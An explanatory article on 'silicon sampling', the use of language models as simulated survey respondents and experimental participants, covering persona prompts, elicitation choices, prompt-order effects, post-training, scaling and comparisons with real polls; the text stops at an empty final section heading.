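# Language models as simulated participants in social and behavioral science

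## What is a silicon sample, and why was it proposed?

A silicon sample is a set of simulated survey respondents or experimental subjects that a researcher generates with a language model and uses to represent a human population. The researcher might write a persona prompt, a short text describing one simulated participant, such as "I am 45 years old, I am a woman, I live in Ohio, I vote Republican." A poll question follows, such as whether the government should spend more on public schools. The model continues the text, and the researcher treats the continuation as that woman's answer. The researcher then changes the age, sex, state and party, runs the model again for thousands of profiles, and tallies the answers as a pollster would. The term "silicon sampling" dates from 2022, and hundreds of projects in several disciplines have since used the method.

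### What a language model does

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. After the words "Can you come", it gives "home" a high probability and "bananas" a very low one. If the last word changes to "eat", "bananas" becomes more likely than "home". To write a sentence, the program draws one piece at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Everything already in the text affects the next draw, which is why a persona prompt can change the answer to a poll question. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can give different answers on different runs.

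Developers set these probabilities in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts an enormous body of text well, most of it from the internet. A model at this stage imitates its sources, including their prejudices and errors. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant by tuning it on examples of instructions carried out well and of polite refusals, and often on people's ratings of alternative answers.

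Post-training helps researchers because the tuned model follows instructions, where a raw model may just write more of them. It also pulls the model's answers away from what people actually write. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared six open models before and after post-training. Each prompt had a member of one group say they liked, disliked or felt indifferent toward a group, then asked for that person's opinion of it. A third of the prompts stated a dislike, and about a third of the raw models' completions were negative, compared with about 9% of the tuned models'. Companies want chatbots to be less negative, but this change removes much of what researchers studying prejudice are trying to observe.

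### What surveys and experiments estimate

A survey estimates how opinions or habits are distributed in a population by questioning part of it. The simplest result is a marginal distribution, the share of the population giving each answer to a single question, such as 52% yes, 40% no and 8% unsure. Variance measures how widely individual answers scatter around their average. If everyone in one town rates the mayor 5 out of 10 and another town is split evenly between 0 and 10, the averages are the same but the variance is much higher in the second town. Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities rise and fall together, as age and church attendance might.

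A randomized experiment measures the effect of a change. For example, a researcher might randomly assign people to read an article about vaccines or to read nothing, then ask everyone the same question. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average. The treatment effect is how much the treatment, here reading the article, changes the average outcome.

A simulation can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. If every simulated participant is ten points too favorable to vaccines, the marginal distribution is wrong, but the error cancels when the researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's. Evidence that a model matches polls therefore does not show that it predicts experiments, or vice versa.

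### The first silicon samples

The method came out of a dispute about bias in language models. Researchers had shown that these models reproduce the racial and economic prejudices in their training text, and most discussions treated this as a single fault to fix. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) argued in *Out of One, Many* that a model trained on the writing of many kinds of people contains many biases, some of them conflicting, and that the right context can bring out the outlook of a particular group. They studied GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had released in 2020. *Political Analysis* published the paper in 2023.

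People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any country, and silicon sampling was the authors' remedy for this. Call a person's vote V and a person's background B. Then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

which means that a candidate's overall share is the share within each kind of person, multiplied by how common that kind is, and added up. Left to itself, GPT-3 supplies both terms, and its idea of how common each kind of person is comes from its training text. Argyle and colleagues replaced that term with real people. They took backgrounds from respondents to existing surveys, chiefly the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters, and wrote one first-person backstory for each.

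Suppose, for example, that a model's Republican personas vote Republican 90% of the time and its Democratic personas 5% of the time. If Republicans wrote 30% of the relevant text, the model without personas would put the Republican vote at 30.5%. With equal numbers of each persona, the figure becomes 47.5%. Choosing the backstories corrects the mix of people, but it can't fix a model that is wrong about how Republicans vote.

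A silicon sample therefore depends on the model giving the right answers for a given background. Argyle and colleagues named this property algorithmic fidelity, meaning how closely the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model's output match those in the corresponding human groups. They proposed four criteria for it.

- *Social science Turing test:* readers cannot tell the generated responses from human ones.
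- *Backward continuity:* readers can infer the persona's characteristics from the response.
- *Forward continuity:* the response follows naturally from the persona prompt in form, tone and content.
- *Pattern correspondence:* ideas, demographics and behavior relate to one another as they do in human data.

They set no numerical threshold for any of these and asked instead for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

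Their first study used a survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. GPT-3 produced lists for a matching silicon sample, and 2,873 people judged a pool of 7,675 human and generated texts without knowing which was which. They judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to be human. They also guessed the list-writer's party more often than chance (one in three), though they were right less often for GPT-3's lists (52.2%) than for human lists (59.5%).

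The second study asked for votes. Each backstory drew on up to ten facts from an ANES respondent, among them race, age, ideology, party and church attendance, and ended with an unfinished sentence about whom the person had voted for. The table gives the share choosing the Republican over the Democrat, and the correlation between each real respondent's vote and the vote of the matching simulated participant. (The figure is a tetrachoric correlation, a version made for yes-or-no data.)

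| Election | ANES respondents | GPT-3 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (Romney) | 40.4% | 39.1% | 0.90 |
| 2016 (Trump) | 47.7% | 43.2% | 0.92 |
| 2020 (Trump) | 41.2% | 47.2% | 0.94 |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the model could not have learned the 2020 result from it. The high correlations are still easy to overrate, because the backstories included party and ideology, which are usually enough to guess an American's vote. The match was poor only for pure independents, whose party affiliation gives no clue to their vote, and it was especially poor in 2020. The overall vote shares were off by 1.3, 4.5 and 6 points, and an error of 4.5 points is enough to predict the wrong winner in a close election.

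In the last study, GPT-3 received a respondent's answers to eleven questions from the 2016 ANES and predicted the answer to a twelfth, repeating this for each question. The paper then measured the association between each pair of items with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. The human and simulated values differed by 0.026 on average. This is the paper's best evidence for pattern correspondence, because weak links in the human data stayed weak in the simulated data. A model that only exaggerated stereotypes would have inflated them.

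Argyle and colleagues argued that researchers could use GPT-3 with confidence to explore hypotheses before paying for human subjects. They limited this conclusion to American politics and did not expect simulated participants to match their human counterparts individually.

### Proposals from economics and psychology

Others arrived at similar ideas at about the same time. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023), first circulated in August 2022, proposed "Turing Experiments", in which a model has to reproduce the behavior of a whole sample of participants in a known study.

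Economists have long reasoned about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who pursues goals rationally. They give this person a budget, preferences and a situation, and deduce what the person would do. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, proposed treating a language model the same way and called the result *Homo silicus*. Their first draft used GPT-3, and they repeated the work on newer models for a 2026 revision.

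One experiment by Horton and colleagues used a classic survey question that asks whether it is fair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a storm. In the original study, about 82% of people called it unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and four new prices between $16 and $100. Left-leaning personas rated the increases as less fair, and larger increases generally drew harsher ratings. The result held when the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the story in ways designed to reverse it. But in about half of the 24 combinations of persona and price, all 100 runs gave the same answer, which would be unlikely among 100 real people who shared a political view.

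Another experiment shows why the personas matter. In a dictator game, one player chooses between two ways of dividing money with another. Without a persona, Llama 3 tended to choose selfishly, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to maximize the combined payoff. None of them chose as the human players did, although the original paper was almost certainly in their training data. Horton and colleagues then wrote three personas (selfish, fair-minded, and concerned with the total payoff) and found the mixture that best fitted the human choices. On a different set of games, the mixture's average squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for the models without personas. The improvement depended on having human data to fit and a theory of which motives matter in such games.

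In psychology, *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 464 short scenarios from five published papers, such as yelling at a server or saving someone from a passing car. The model's ratings of how moral each act was had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human ratings. To check for training leakage, where a model has already seen the test material, the researchers gave it the beginning of a scenario and looked at whether it completed the original wording. It did not, according to *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, an online review of these early studies. That check can catch word-for-word memory of a scenario, but it would miss a model that had absorbed the findings in other words.

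GPT-3.5's ratings differed from people's in some cases. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues suspected that the model did well where obvious features, such as intent and a vulnerable victim, determine the judgment, and poorly where two values conflict. They called the result "just one anecdote". A correlation between averages also doesn't measure how much people disagree, and Dillion and colleagues warned that a model tends to reduce that disagreement to a single typical opinion.

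### Why researchers wanted it

Nearly every proposal mentions cost and speed. Argyle and colleagues spent $29 on GPT-3 for their word-list study, and Horton and colleagues ran their experiments in minutes, far less time than human studies take. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, quotes the researcher Jacy Anthis describing work with human subjects as "time-consuming, expensive, and hard to replicate." Pollsters also find that a much smaller share of the people they contact agree to answer than a few decades ago. Online panels may not solve this problem. Grossmann, Feinberg and colleagues (2023), in *AI and the transformation of social science research*, predicted that language models would spoil the paid crowdwork platforms that many social scientists rely on, because nobody would be able to tell a bot's open-ended answers from a person's.

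Simulated participants also allow study designs that don't work with people. They can answer long questionnaires without fatigue. Horton and colleagues gave the same simulated participant four versions of a budget question, each presenting a different option as the existing policy. A human participant would have noticed the manipulation by the second version, but the model starts each run with no memory of the last.

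Other arguments concern people whom researchers cannot reach or should not put at risk. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists proposals to simulate elites, small minorities and people of the past, and to repeat designs like the Stanford prison experiment, the 1971 study in which students played guards and prisoners. Grossmann and colleagues suggested simulating predators and victims for research on online sexual abuse, where taking part could traumatize real people. These uses are the most attractive and the hardest to defend, because they are meant for cases where no human data exist to check the answers against. Dillion and colleagues noted that a model cannot represent cultures absent from its training text, and gave the Hadza of Tanzania as an example.

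### Four ambitions

Much of the argument over silicon samples arises because people use the name for different projects. The most ambitious is to replace human participants. According to Hullman and colleagues, researchers usually try to do this by showing that a model matches human data in one setting, then trusting it in a related setting where no human data exist. That inference depends on the two settings sharing whatever made the model accurate, which is usually unknown. Even Dillion and colleagues, who were early enthusiasts, thought models would probably never fully replace people. Some companies have been less cautious, and in 2023 one was already offering "synthetic AI participants" for studies. Some critics object to replacing people no matter how accurate the models become.

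A more modest approach keeps the human sample and adds simulated answers to it. A researcher might survey 500 people, simulate answers for those 500 and for 5,000 others, measure the model's error by comparing the real and simulated answers of the 500, and use that error to correct the results from the larger set. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration. It gives unbiased estimates under stated assumptions, and the precision it adds depends on how well the model predicts people's answers.

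Researchers can pilot a study on simulated participants before recruiting people, to find confusing questions, compare designs and pick hypotheses worth testing. Horton and colleagues regard this as the most obvious use of simulation and compare it to building a toy model in economic theory. The standard of proof is lower because a human study follows. They also note that trained social scientists are poor at forecasting the results of experiments, so a model can help without being very good at it. A false lead wastes one study, but wrongly finding no effect can do more harm, because the researcher may drop a sound hypothesis and never learn of the error.

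The remaining project is to study the model itself, with human data serving at most as a comparison. The review *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) separates this work from silicon sampling, and Horton and colleagues likewise distinguish it from their own. The same output can be used to study the model or to study people. For example, Llama 3's selfish play without a persona is a finding about Llama 3. It would support a claim about people only with evidence that people play the same way, and in this case they did not.

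## How is a simulated participant made, and how much do the choices matter?

Making simulated participants for any purpose involves a series of small decisions, and the field has no agreed rule for most of them. To illustrate the steps, suppose a city council wants to know whether residents would support free buses paid for by a small rise in property tax, and offers the answers yes, no and unsure. The figures in this example are invented.

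### From one question to a poll result

The researcher first chooses a model, which limits what the prompt can look like. A base model, which has only been pre-trained, needs a prompt that is an unfinished text, such as "I rent a flat near the station and don't own a car. When they asked me whether buses should be free, I answered". A post-trained model can take the question directly. For this reason, Lyman and colleagues had to write two versions of the same prompt in one of their studies, with sentences beginning "I am" for base models and "You are" for post-trained ones.

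The next choice is the persona, which at its simplest lists a few demographic facts. Even one fact can matter a great deal. In European survey data cited in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. A fuller persona adds the person's answers to other survey questions. The fullest includes the transcript of a long interview, which is one way to build a digital twin, a simulated participant meant to answer as one particular person would.

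Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested three language models on a 2024 survey of Taiwanese voters. Each prompt gave a respondent's demographics, 28 of that person's answers and the overall distribution of answers in the population, and the model had to predict the person's answers to 14 other questions. The best model was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always guessing the most common answer. A conventional statistical model that had only the demographics reached 47.0%. A more flexible one, which learned from the demographics and the 28 answers of about 960 other respondents, reached 58.3%. Demographics alone were almost useless here, and most of the useful information was in the earlier answers.

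Some of that information is less interesting than it looks because questionnaires contain similar questions. According to *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), Arnulf and colleagues found in 2014 that the similarity in wording between questions could explain 60% to 86% of the variance in people's answers to a leadership questionnaire. A program that only compares wording can therefore predict many answers from the answers to similar questions. A language model has to predict answers better than such a program before its success counts as evidence that it can simulate people.

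Adding detail to a persona can also make its answers less accurate. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) simulated shoppers and expanded the personas in twelve stages, from 14 demographic facts to 30 facts that included personality scores and attitudes to risk. The error, measured against real people's answers, fell at first and then rose. Gui and Toubia suspect that the model gives weight to every fact in the prompt, including facts that a shopper would never think about.

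The researcher also has to choose whether to write the prompt in the first, second or third person. "I am a 34-year-old renter" and "You are a 34-year-old renter" both prompt the model to answer in character, so it has to commit to one answer. "How would a 34-year-old renter answer?" prompts it for a forecast, which can report that such renters disagree.

A researcher can ask the questions in a survey separately or together. When the researcher asks the bus question alone, the model's answer depends only on the persona. When the bus question follows one about property taxes, the answer also depends on the model's answer about taxes, which is now part of the text that the model continues. People's earlier answers also influence their later ones, but the influence may not be equally strong in a model.

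The researcher then needs an answer to record. Suppose that for personas under 50 the model assigns a probability of 60% to yes, 35% to no and 5% to unsure, and for older personas 40%, 55% and 5%. In this city 70% of adults are under 50. Weighting the two groups by size gives estimated support of 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%.

If the researcher records only the most likely answer for each persona, every younger persona answers yes, every older one answers no, and support comes out at 70%. This is what happens when the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into each draw, is zero. The researcher could instead ask the model to estimate how 100 residents in each group would split. It might estimate 50 yes, 30 no and 20 unsure for the younger group, and 40, 40 and 20 for the older group, which makes 47% support overall.

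| How the researcher gets the answer | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the probability of each option | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| Record only the likeliest option | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Ask for an estimate of the shares | 47% | 33% | 20% |

Every row uses the same model and the same residents, yet depending on the row, the council could read the result as a landslide or as less than a majority. The simulation itself doesn't show which row is closest to what residents think. More runs would make each row more precise but wouldn't bring the rows closer together.

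### Turning free text into a rating

Many surveys ask for a rating from 1 to 5, and models do this badly when they have to reply with only a number. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 Colgate-Palmolive surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product. Most people chose 4 or 5. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash played the same people and gave a number directly, they usually chose 3 and almost never 1 or 5.

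The researchers' alternative, semantic similarity rating (SSR), lets the model answer in its own words, then scores the answer with a separate embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers write five anchor statements, one for each point on the scale, from something like "It's very unlikely that I'd buy it" to "It's very likely that I'd buy it", and measure how similar the reply is to each.

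Suppose a simulated shopper writes "I might give it a try", and the reply's similarities to anchors 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.53, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.63 (also invented numbers). The similarities are close together because all the sentences are about buying something, so the method subtracts the lowest from each, leaving 0, 0.03, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.13. Dividing by their total, 0.40, gives probabilities of 0%, 7.5%, 20%, 40% and 32.5%. The reply is recorded as this distribution of ratings, which averages just under 4. Maier and colleagues used six sets of anchors and averaged the results.

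They compared SSR with direct ratings and with a version in which the model wrote a reply and a fresh copy of the same model scored it. The figures below are for GPT-4o. The distribution score is 1 when the simulated and human ratings have identical distributions.

| Method | Product ranking, as a share of the human ceiling | Match to human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct number | about 80% | 0.26 |
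| Free text, then a rating by the model | 85% | 0.72 |
| Semantic similarity rating | 90% | 0.88 |

The paper describes the 90% as a share of human test-retest reliability, but nobody took a survey twice. Maier and colleagues split each survey's respondents at random into two halves, calculated each half's average rating, and measured the correlation between the halves across the 57 products. They repeated this 2,000 times to get the ceiling. The correlation between half of the people and the simulated participants was 90% as high. If the human halves had a correlation of 0.7, the simulated figure would be 0.63. The 90% concerns how products rank on average, not how many individual answers matched.

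The result is also not evidence about sales. The products existed only as descriptions, people reported only their intentions, and the researchers did not compare either kind of answer with actual purchases. They acknowledge that simulated consumers cannot capture budgets or exposure to marketing. They also tuned the anchor statements by hand on these same 57 surveys, so the result may be worse on new ones.

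One of their side experiments shows why a single measure of accuracy isn't enough. When Gemini was given no demographic facts, the distribution of its ratings was even closer to the human one, scoring 0.91, but the accuracy of its product ranking fell from 92% of the ceiling to 50%. It rated nearly everything 4 or 5, as people did, but lost much of the difference between popular and unpopular products.

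In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) later tested the step of turning written replies into numbers on its own. She found that language models scored the replies more accurately than SSR did, at 87% for Claude and 83% for GPT-4o. However, the models' errors leaned in one direction and had only about a quarter of the variance of SSR's errors, even when GPT-4o scored text that Claude had written. On this evidence, the reason to use SSR is to avoid having language models score text written by language models, rather than to gain accuracy.

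### Labels and word order

Reading the probabilities of the options directly, as in the top row of the bus table, avoids the problem of scoring text, but the probabilities can depend on how the options are labeled. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3, without personas. They recorded the probability that each model gave to the labels A, B, C and so on. Every model favored A, whichever answer carried that label. With GPT-2, reversing the two options in the question about sex switched the simulated population between mostly female and mostly male.

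The obvious way to correct for the order of the options is to ask the question with them in every possible order and average the results. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this, the base models' answers became almost uniform. Most Americans say they have not given birth in the past year, but a base model was about as likely to answer yes as no. This also undermines a common way of finding out whose opinions a model reflects, because a model that answers nearly at random will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided, whatever its training text contained. Post-trained models did somewhat better, and among those with more than 70 billion parameters, post-training tended to bring the answers closer to the census. All of these models are now old, but shuffling the options takes so little effort that there is no good reason to skip it.

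Survey researchers know a lot about how wording affects people's answers, and it would help if models reacted the same way. Tjuatja and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, changed poll questions in ways known to shift human answers and in ways that people ignore, such as typos and swapped letters. The models generally did not react as people do, so experience with human respondents is a poor guide to which prompt changes are harmless.

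The order of facts within a persona can also matter. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026, draft paper) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of 200 respondents to a large American political survey and asked for their views on 30 policies. It repeated this 100 times, shuffling the order of the same demographic and ideological facts. The gap between the highest and lowest support across the repetitions was 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the policy, and at least 10 points for 13 of the 30. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%.

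These gaps are between the most extreme of 100 runs. The standard deviation was between 1.3 and 4 points, so two orderings picked at random would usually give much closer results. Some of the variation may come from the random draws, and Shor and colleagues tested only one old model in this way. Still, a researcher who writes a single template picks one ordering without knowing where in the range its result falls.

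### 252 versions of the same study

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, examined what happens when several such choices combine. He took 85 people who had completed two psychological scales, one measuring belief in a just world (the idea that people get what they deserve) and the other comparing gut feelings toward Black and white Americans. He then simulated all 85 in 252 ways, varying the model (nine in total), the temperature or reasoning setting, the amount of demographic information, and whether the questions came one at a time, one scale at a time or all together.

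The two scales had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people, but among the simulated ones it ranged from −0.26 to 0.71, depending on the configuration. A researcher could therefore have reported a positive correlation, a negative correlation or none between belief in a just world and a preference for white people. No configuration ranked the individuals well either, as the correlation between people's real and simulated scores never rose above 0.36 on either scale.

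The most accurate configuration for the link between the scales used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave 0.17 at 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Cummins presents this as a sign of how much a minor setting matters, but the up-and-down pattern also looks like noise. With 85 participants, chance moves a correlation by about 0.1 in either direction. By this rough estimate, 250 runs of one fixed procedure with a true value near 0.2 would mostly fall between −0.1 and 0.5. The actual spread was clearly wider, so the choices did matter, but comparing two runs can't show which choice was responsible.

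The average over all configurations was 0.21, close to the human figure. This is some evidence for averaging many setups, but the match may be luck because it comes from a single pair of scales.

Cummins also found that configurations that reproduced the distribution of answers on one scale were no better than others at reproducing it on a second, which makes it hard to find the best settings once and reuse them. Hullman and colleagues class prompt tuning and similar repairs as heuristics, useful for exploring but without any statistical guarantee. Cummins recommends running many defensible configurations, showing the full spread of results, and registering the chosen configuration in advance. Otherwise a researcher can keep adjusting the prompt until the simulated responses support the hypothesis.

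### Changing one fact changes others

Another difficulty for experiments is that changing one detail in a prompt can change what the model assumes about details the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia simulated shoppers choosing whether to buy 40 grocery products, varying the price from zero to twice the usual level and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. When they asked the model, GPT-4o mini, to fill in missing details, its answers varied with the price. When the price was higher, the model gave a higher price on the last visit, a higher price for the rival brand and a later expiry date.

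In a real store, prices do go together like this, and the model learned from text about real stores. But an experimenter wants to know what happens when one price changes and the rest of the world stays put. Let D be the price, Y the decision to buy, and U the circumstances that the prompt leaves out. An experiment measures

P(Y | do(D)) = Σ P(Y | D, U) × P(U),

where do(D) means that the experimenter sets the price, which leaves the circumstances as they were. The simulation's output is closer to

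P(Y | D) = Σ P(Y | D, U) × P(U | D),

in which the circumstances shift along with the price.

For example, suppose that shoppers buy a soda 70% of the time when a rival brand costs the same and 20% of the time when the rival is cheaper. Both cost $4. If an experimenter raises the soda's price to $6, its purchase rate should fall from 70% to 20%. But if a prompt mentioning a $6 soda leads the model to treat the rival as costing $6 too in 80% of runs, the simulated purchase rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. The simulated drop is 10 percentage points instead of 50, even though the model correctly predicts how shoppers behave in each situation.

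Gui and Toubia compared the simulation with a survey of about 1,000 Americans. The share of respondents willing to buy fell steadily as the price rose, but the simulated share rose and then fell, so a moderately expensive product appeared to sell better than a cheap one.

Stating missing facts in the prompt can remove one distortion and introduce another. Adding demographics helped, but when the prompt for Coca-Cola also gave the rival's price, simulated shoppers bought the Coke whenever it cost no more than the rival and never otherwise. Real shoppers are less attentive to price differences, and mentioning the rival's price had made the comparison too prominent.

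Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model about the experiment, including that the price is random and the range it comes from. Researchers normally hide this from human participants, who might otherwise try to give the expected answer. Revealing it improved every GPT model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of buying fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still very large. Some of the gain may come from a move to the third person, because the revised prompt also asked the model to act as an expert predicting a customer's behavior, while the original asked it to act as the customer. Training the model on human answers beforehand cut the error to between 0.11 and 0.13.

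### What post-training changes

Post-training softens models' negative opinions of other groups and also makes models break character. Lyman and colleagues gave base and post-trained models the same unfinished sentences. About 40% of the post-trained models' replies moralized about the opinion in the prompt, compared with about 1% of the base models' replies. When post-trained models were given little or no instruction, about two-thirds of their replies included remarks made as an AI assistant. Telling them not to editorialize cut this to just under a quarter, but refusals became more common. With this instruction, nearly 80% of base-model replies matched the persona's stated attitude, and post-trained models scored almost 20 points lower.

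Lyman and colleagues then repeated the word-list study from *Out of One, Many*, in which Americans gave four words for each political party, with simulated versions of 1,322 respondents. Post-training had mixed effects. Most post-trained models gave only the four words, while most base models continued into unrelated text. Post-trained models also mentioned social groups about as often as people did, while base models mentioned them too often. But base models were more negative than people, and post-trained models were too positive and too mild. Human respondents used negative words for Republicans more often than for Democrats. Base models reproduced that gap, but post-trained models mostly erased it, so a study of partisan hostility that relied on post-trained models would underestimate it.

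Removing the refusals doesn't simply restore the lost attitudes. Ku and colleagues used a technique that deletes a model's tendency to refuse, then reran their Taiwanese survey. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 2.3 points for Google's Gemma 3, and barely changed for Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The spread of answers widened slightly in gpt-oss and shrank in the other two. Post-training also instills behaviors other than refusal, and the technique leaves those in place.

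### Do larger and newer models simulate better?

Many of the failures above come from old or small models, so it matters whether progress will fix them. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, trace the effect of scale with 85 base models that share a design and a source of training text but differ in size and in the computation spent on training them. They set the models three tasks: matching opinions in the World Values Survey, predicting people's choices in psychology experiments, and predicting how participants in a long-running American study would answer in 2019 from their answers since 1986. The error L fell with the computation C roughly as

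log(L) = β log(C) + α,

with β negative, so that each tenfold increase in computation cut the error by about the same proportion. This rule explained between 85% and 97% of the variation among models, depending on the task. Nobody had trained the models to simulate people, and they still improved at it as they got better at predicting text.

Ziems and colleagues then examined how accuracy changes with scale in 35 larger open models, with up to 70 billion parameters. The expected gains varied widely between tasks. In one experiment on learning from rewards, the best model predicted 72% of choices, and they estimate that reaching 90% would take about 40 times more computation. For the long-running American study, raising accuracy from 65% to 70% would take more than 1,000 times more, and the trend levels off at 77%. About a third of the psychology experiments showed little prospect of improvement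 from scale, including tasks that involve attitudes to risk and tasks where people carry over what they learned from a similar problem. On most of the tasks where scale had shown little promise, larger models did no better than smaller ones even after extra training on human data, though that test only included models with up to 8 billion parameters.

The longer extrapolations need care. For opinions in Myanmar, Ziems and colleagues estimate that 83 times more computation could bring the error close to zero. That estimate assumes the error falls by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in computation, but under the proportional rule above, it would keep shrinking without reaching zero. They also predict that simulating people in well-documented countries such as Canada will become cheaper and more reliable than surveying them. Their evidence covers only multiple-choice tasks and base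 models. Most researchers use post-trained models, and the strongest of these are now far more capable than any model in the study.

Comparisons of post-trained models show smaller gains. Ku and colleagues found that Qwen3.5, with 27 billion parameters, slightly outperformed gpt-oss, with 120 billion. In the draft by Shor and colleagues, the large commercial models matched individual Americans' policy views 70.7% of the time on average, and models small enough to run on a laptop did so about 67% of the time. GPT-5 mini scored 70.5%, barely above the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo at 69.9%. These models differ in their training as well as their size, which could hide an effect of scale. The personas may also limit accuracy. If a short list of facts about a person doesn't determine their views on tariffs, a better model may not predict those views much more accurately than a worse one.

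## How closely do simulated samples match opinion polls?

Researchers usually score a simulated poll by its average error, which is the average gap in percentage points between simulated and human answers. If 52% of people answer yes to a question, 40% no and 8% unsure, while a simulated sample gives 60%, 38% and 2%, the gaps are 8, 2 and 6 points, so the average error is 5.3 points. Election studies often score the margin between two candidates instead, which doubles the measured error. If a simulation gives 54% to one candidate in a tied two-way race, it is off by 4 points on that candidate's share and 8 points on the margin.

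Human polls have errors too, and some of that error is chance. If n people chosen at random answer a question and a share p of them say yes, the true share will lie within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

of p about 19 times in 20. For 5,166 people who are evenly divided, this comes to 1.4 percentage points. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives a margin of 1.6 points for a survey of that size, since weighting the answers to match the population costs some precision.

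The formula leaves out non-random errors, such as those that arise when people who refuse to take part differ from those who agree. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study*, from a company that sells simulated participants, reports a typical error of 1 to 3 points for panels that recruit people at random and 5 to 6 points for panels of volunteers. A simulated poll with an average error of 5 points would therefore be about as accurate as a cheap online survey of volunteers.

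Sampling error is larger in small groups. With 100 respondents the margin of error is almost 10 points, so a simulated figure that differs from the poll result by 8 points might be the more accurate of the two.

### Early tests

Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put questions from Pew's surveys to GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. According to *AI-generated survey data*, an online review of this research, every demographic group they examined gave answers closer to those of the American public as a whole than any of the models did. Tuning on human ratings made the models' answers match the public's less well.

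In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 the characteristics of real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 ANES and had it answer as each of them, rating their feelings toward 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the human averages, but individual ratings varied much less among the simulated respondents than among the real ones.

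Besides averages, researchers usually want to know how much a rating changes with, for example, age or education when other traits stay the same, which a regression coefficient measures. *AI-generated survey data* reports that Bisbee and colleagues found 48% of the coefficients they estimated from simulated answers were wrong, and 32% of the wrong coefficients had the opposite sign. A researcher might therefore conclude that older people like a group more when they actually like it less. The same prompt also gave different results in April and July 2023, because OpenAI can change a model without changing its name.

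### Pew's test of digital twins

Both of those studies used models that are now old. In September 2026, Pew Research Center, an American nonprofit that runs large surveys, published a newer test, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* Its researchers built digital twins from profile information and compared the twins' answers with high-quality polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The results also varied with the AI model.

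Pew's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) found that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Recording only the most likely answer for each persona, as in the free-bus example, can produce both errors. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans favor a policy, this method would give 100% and 0%, making each party look unanimous and turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap. Models rarely go this far, but giving the typical answer too often pushes results in the same direction.

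In May 2026, Pew Research Center said that studies, including its own, had found that AI-generated estimates stereotype groups, represent Republicans' views less well and understate disagreement.

Pew has no synthetic product to defend and doesn't depend on selling surveys, but it does have a position on simulated respondents. In *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, Deane (2026) writes that "real people, not machines, answer our surveys" and that Pew does not use AI to model public opinion. That position is a reason to look for the same pattern in other researchers' work, and several groups have found it.

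### Accurate totals, inaccurate groups

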